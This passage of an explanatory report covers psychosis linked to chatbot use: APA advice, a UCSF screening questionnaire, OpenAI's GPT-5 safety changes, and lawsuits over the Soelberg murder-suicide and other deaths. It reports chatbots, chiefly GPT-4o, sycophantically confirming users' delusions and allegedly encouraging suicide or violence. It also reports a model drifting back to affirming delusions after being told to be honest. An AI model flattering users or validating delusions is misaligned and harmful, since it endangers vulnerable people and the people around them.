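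The American Psychological Association, which is separate from the psychiatrists' association that publishes Psychiatric News, issued advice for chatbot users in June 2026. It recommends that users check any mental-health information with a health care practitioner, ask the chatbot for strategies that match research-backed therapies, and prompt it to challenge their thinking. It also recommends limiting chatbot use so that it does not interfere with sleep, work or social life. Epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026) adds that clinicians should ask about chatbot use and watch for dependency or distorted thinking that the chatbot reinforces.

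Asking a chatbot to disagree may help someone who still has doubts, but a person with a fixed delusion has little reason to try it. The effect also may not last. In Luthra's test, a model told to be honest went back to affirming delusions within a few turns. The advice about sleep is sounder because it doesn't depend on the chatbot giving better replies.

Many clinicians will have reason to use such advice. In the association's survey of more than 1,200 psychologists, 77% said their patients were using AI, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*. A psychologist with only one such patient could answer yes, so the figure is not the share of patients who use AI.

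### The UCSF questionnaire

Karthik Sarma's group at UCSF is developing a questionnaire to screen for problematic chatbot use, much as doctors already screen for depression or heavy drinking. It starts with warning signs that psychiatrists use for gambling and internet gaming, such as hiding the habit from others, doing worse at work or school, and trying to stop without success. Sarma told UCSF Magazine that his group had identified three possible additions:

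- Functional dependence means that a person can no longer complete tasks without a chatbot.
- Relational dependence means that a person would rather talk to a chatbot than to family or friends, or feels that it understands them better than anyone else.
- The third factor concerns AI literacy. It covers how often a person believes AI over a human expert, and whether they think the chatbot has feelings or consciousness.

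Sarma said none of these is necessarily a problem alone, but the combination may be. A programmer who cannot work without ChatGPT might score high on functional dependence and still be well. Someone who prefers a chatbot's company, trusts it over a doctor and believes it is alive would be more worrying, although even that person may not be psychotic.

The group was still creating the questionnaire in fall 2026, and Sarma offered no evidence that it had been validated. To validate it, researchers would have psychiatrists interview people without seeing their scores, then check whether the scores matched the psychiatrists' judgments. They would also need to follow high and low scorers over time to learn whether the questionnaire predicts psychosis or only heavy use. The people who most need help may not answer accurately, because many people with psychosis do not think anything is wrong.

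### OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT

Preda wants chatbots to refuse to play along with delusions, better detect the risk of suicide or violence, and stop treating delusions stored in memory as fact. OpenAI worked mainly on the first two.

For the GPT-5 update it announced in October 2025, OpenAI had clinicians write model replies and rate the ones ChatGPT produced. The company published three measurements of the improvement in difficult mental-health conversations:

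| How OpenAI measured it | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated grading of more than 1,000 test conversations | The August version of GPT-5 | Acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92% |
| An estimate from real ChatGPT traffic | ChatGPT before the update | 65% fewer replies that fell short |
| Clinicians' ratings of replies | GPT-4o | 39% fewer undesirable replies |

In the first test, unacceptable replies fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of about 89%. Software graded the replies against the same guidelines that OpenAI had used to improve the model, so the test partly measured how well the model had learned them. The clinicians' ratings are more independent of the software and show a smaller gain, though against a different comparison model.

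All three figures come from OpenAI and measure its chatbot's replies, so they cannot show that fewer people became psychotic. Outside tests also found that later GPT-5 models endorsed delusions much less often than GPT-4o, but did not find that they had stopped. OpenAI said in the same announcement that it would add emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models.

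OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5, but restored it for paying customers within days because many users complained, including some who had grown attached to it. The company retired it from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That could still be hundreds of thousands of people, probably including many of the most attached. The retirement protected them from GPT-4o's sycophancy, but some also lost what felt like a relationship.

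OpenAI's other safeguards include reminders to take a break during long sessions, parental controls, and software that estimates whether a user is under 18. The reminders could help with lost sleep if people follow them. Parental controls and age estimation would do little for most of the known patients, who are adults. OpenAI's May 2026 method for spotting danger across several conversations did not cover delusions on their own.

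### Character.AI's limits on teenagers

In October 2025 Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November and limit those chats to two hours a day until then. The company said fewer than 10% of its users were under 18, but it based that figure on the ages users had given. How well the restriction works will depend on how well the company can identify teenagers who claim to be adults.

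The change followed lawsuits from families. In October 2024, lawyers filed what they call the first wrongful-death suit against an AI company, after a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide. The suit named Character.AI, its founders and Google. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle it and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to the boy's death.

### The Connecticut killing

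The killing behind the Journal's article took place in Old Greenwich, Connecticut, in August 2025. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in the home they shared, and then himself. He had been talking with ChatGPT for months.

First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a California state court in December 2025. Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court on 29 December, two days after The Wall Street Journal published its article. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the state suit is about whether ChatGPT contributed to Adams's death and the federal suit is about whether it contributed to Soelberg's.

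Both estates claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT defectively and failed to warn of its risks. Lyons alleges that over hundreds of hours ChatGPT confirmed Soelberg's fear that his family was spying on him, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. She says it told him that he was not crazy, that he had computer chips in his brain, and that people he knew were trying to assassinate him. She also alleges that OpenAI rushed or ignored its safety procedures before releasing GPT-4o, the model Soelberg used.

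Lyons calls this a delusional world that Soelberg was "more than ready to believe". She therefore accepts in her complaint that he was vulnerable, much as Keith Sakata said of his patients. She could still win, because under California law a product can be a legal cause of harm if it was a substantial factor in causing it, even when there were other causes. But Lyons also claims that the deaths would not have happened without ChatGPT, which is much harder to prove because Soelberg was already mentally unwell.

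OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it would review the filings. It first asked the federal court to dismiss or pause Lyons's suit because it was so similar to the state suit. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle the federal one. He reasoned that encouraging delusions in a way that leads to violence against another person is not necessarily the same as encouraging them in a way that leads to suicide, and that the risks OpenAI knew about might differ too. His ruling let the suit continue without deciding whether ChatGPT had contributed to either death.

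OpenAI's defense in another case may show how it will answer the claim over Adams's death. A woman sued the company in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument could be weaker in Soelberg's case if his conversations had shown for months that he feared his mother.

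### The other lawsuits

The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy's order of 3 February, brought together 12 state lawsuits, including the one by Adams's estate. One judge can now manage the issues the suits share, but each plaintiff still has a separate claim. OpenAI supported the move, while Adams's estate and the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager, opposed it. Murphy paused all 12 suits until a judge was in place to oversee them.

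Not all of the 12 suits involve psychosis. One plaintiff is Jacob Irwin, whom the Journal had profiled after he was hospitalized with psychosis. Others are relatives of people who died by suicide, which can happen without psychosis. Raine's parents, for example, sued in August 2025 over their son's suicide. They argued that OpenAI could have blocked conversations about self-harm, as it already blocked requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

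On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post saying its top priority was to make sure ChatGPT "doesn’t make a hard moment worse". In a later court filing, it denied causing Raine's death. It argued that he had broken its terms of use, that he had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if that count is correct, it does not show how the chatbot's other messages affected him.

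The plaintiffs' lawyers have made stronger claims than the doctors in the Journal's report. In a November 2025 memorandum asking the Superior Court of California to combine the first eight cases, they wrote that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users". They blamed features such as persistent memory, humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy and constant availability. Psychiatrists cited largely the same features in their accounts of the feedback loop, but most still treated causation as a hypothesis.

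In a later suit, a California man with bipolar disorder claimed that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. Another alleges that ChatGPT fueled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan his murder, Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports.

Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organization that represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits on 16 October. Two, by Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege "AI-induced psychosis" after months of conversation. Hill had longed to communicate with a dead loved one, as Ms. A had in the UCSF case report. The third concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. His family's lawyers say that he had no history of mental-health problems and that ChatGPT led him into conversations that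 convinced him life was suffering. The organization expected all three suits to join the combined cases.

No court had ruled on whether ChatGPT caused anyone's psychosis. In late 2026, the families suing OpenAI were still finding out whether they could hold the company legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*.

### Court filings as evidence

Lawsuits can bring out evidence that doctors rarely see. Plaintiffs may quote weeks or months of conversation, much more than fits in a case report, and show how a belief changed over that time. If a case goes far enough, each side can also demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. The lawyers in the California cases expect to examine terabytes of data, which could include complete chat logs, OpenAI's internal safety tests and any warnings from its staff.

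A complaint, however, contains one side's allegations, and its lawyers choose passages that help their client. Adams's estate drew on conversations that Soelberg had chosen to post on social media, so either he or the lawyers could have left out a message in which ChatGPT doubted him. OpenAI also selects evidence that helps its case, as it did when it counted the times ChatGPT had told Raine to seek help.

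People who sue are also an unusual group. They or their families believe that a chatbot did serious harm, have found a lawyer, and usually have conversations to show. Someone who became psychotic but deleted the conversations is less likely to sue, and someone whom a chatbot persuaded to see a doctor has no reason to. The number of lawsuits also depends on publicity and on how many lawyers are looking for such cases, so it is a poor measure of how common chatbot-linked psychosis is.

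A verdict would carry more weight than a complaint, because both sides would have presented evidence and questioned each other's experts. But a civil jury decides only whether a claim is more likely true than not, and only for the people in that case. If the companies settle, as Character.AI and Google did, much of the evidence may never become public.

### State governments

Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that restricts the use of AI in therapy and penalizes unlicensed AI therapy services. The law could apply to a chatbot that a company markets as a therapist, but it is poorly suited to many of the reported cases, which began with conversations about homework, physics or religion rather than therapy.

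State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, have addressed delusions more directly. On 14 October 2026, those of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI that share many identical passages. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. The states list encouraging paranoia and delusions among the harms, alongside suicide, violence and dangerous medical advice. They also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged.

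The states may have an easier task than the families. To show that OpenAI misled consumers, they would mainly need to prove that its statements about safety were false or misleading. They might be able to do that with the company's test results and internal warnings, without proving that ChatGPT made any particular person psychotic.
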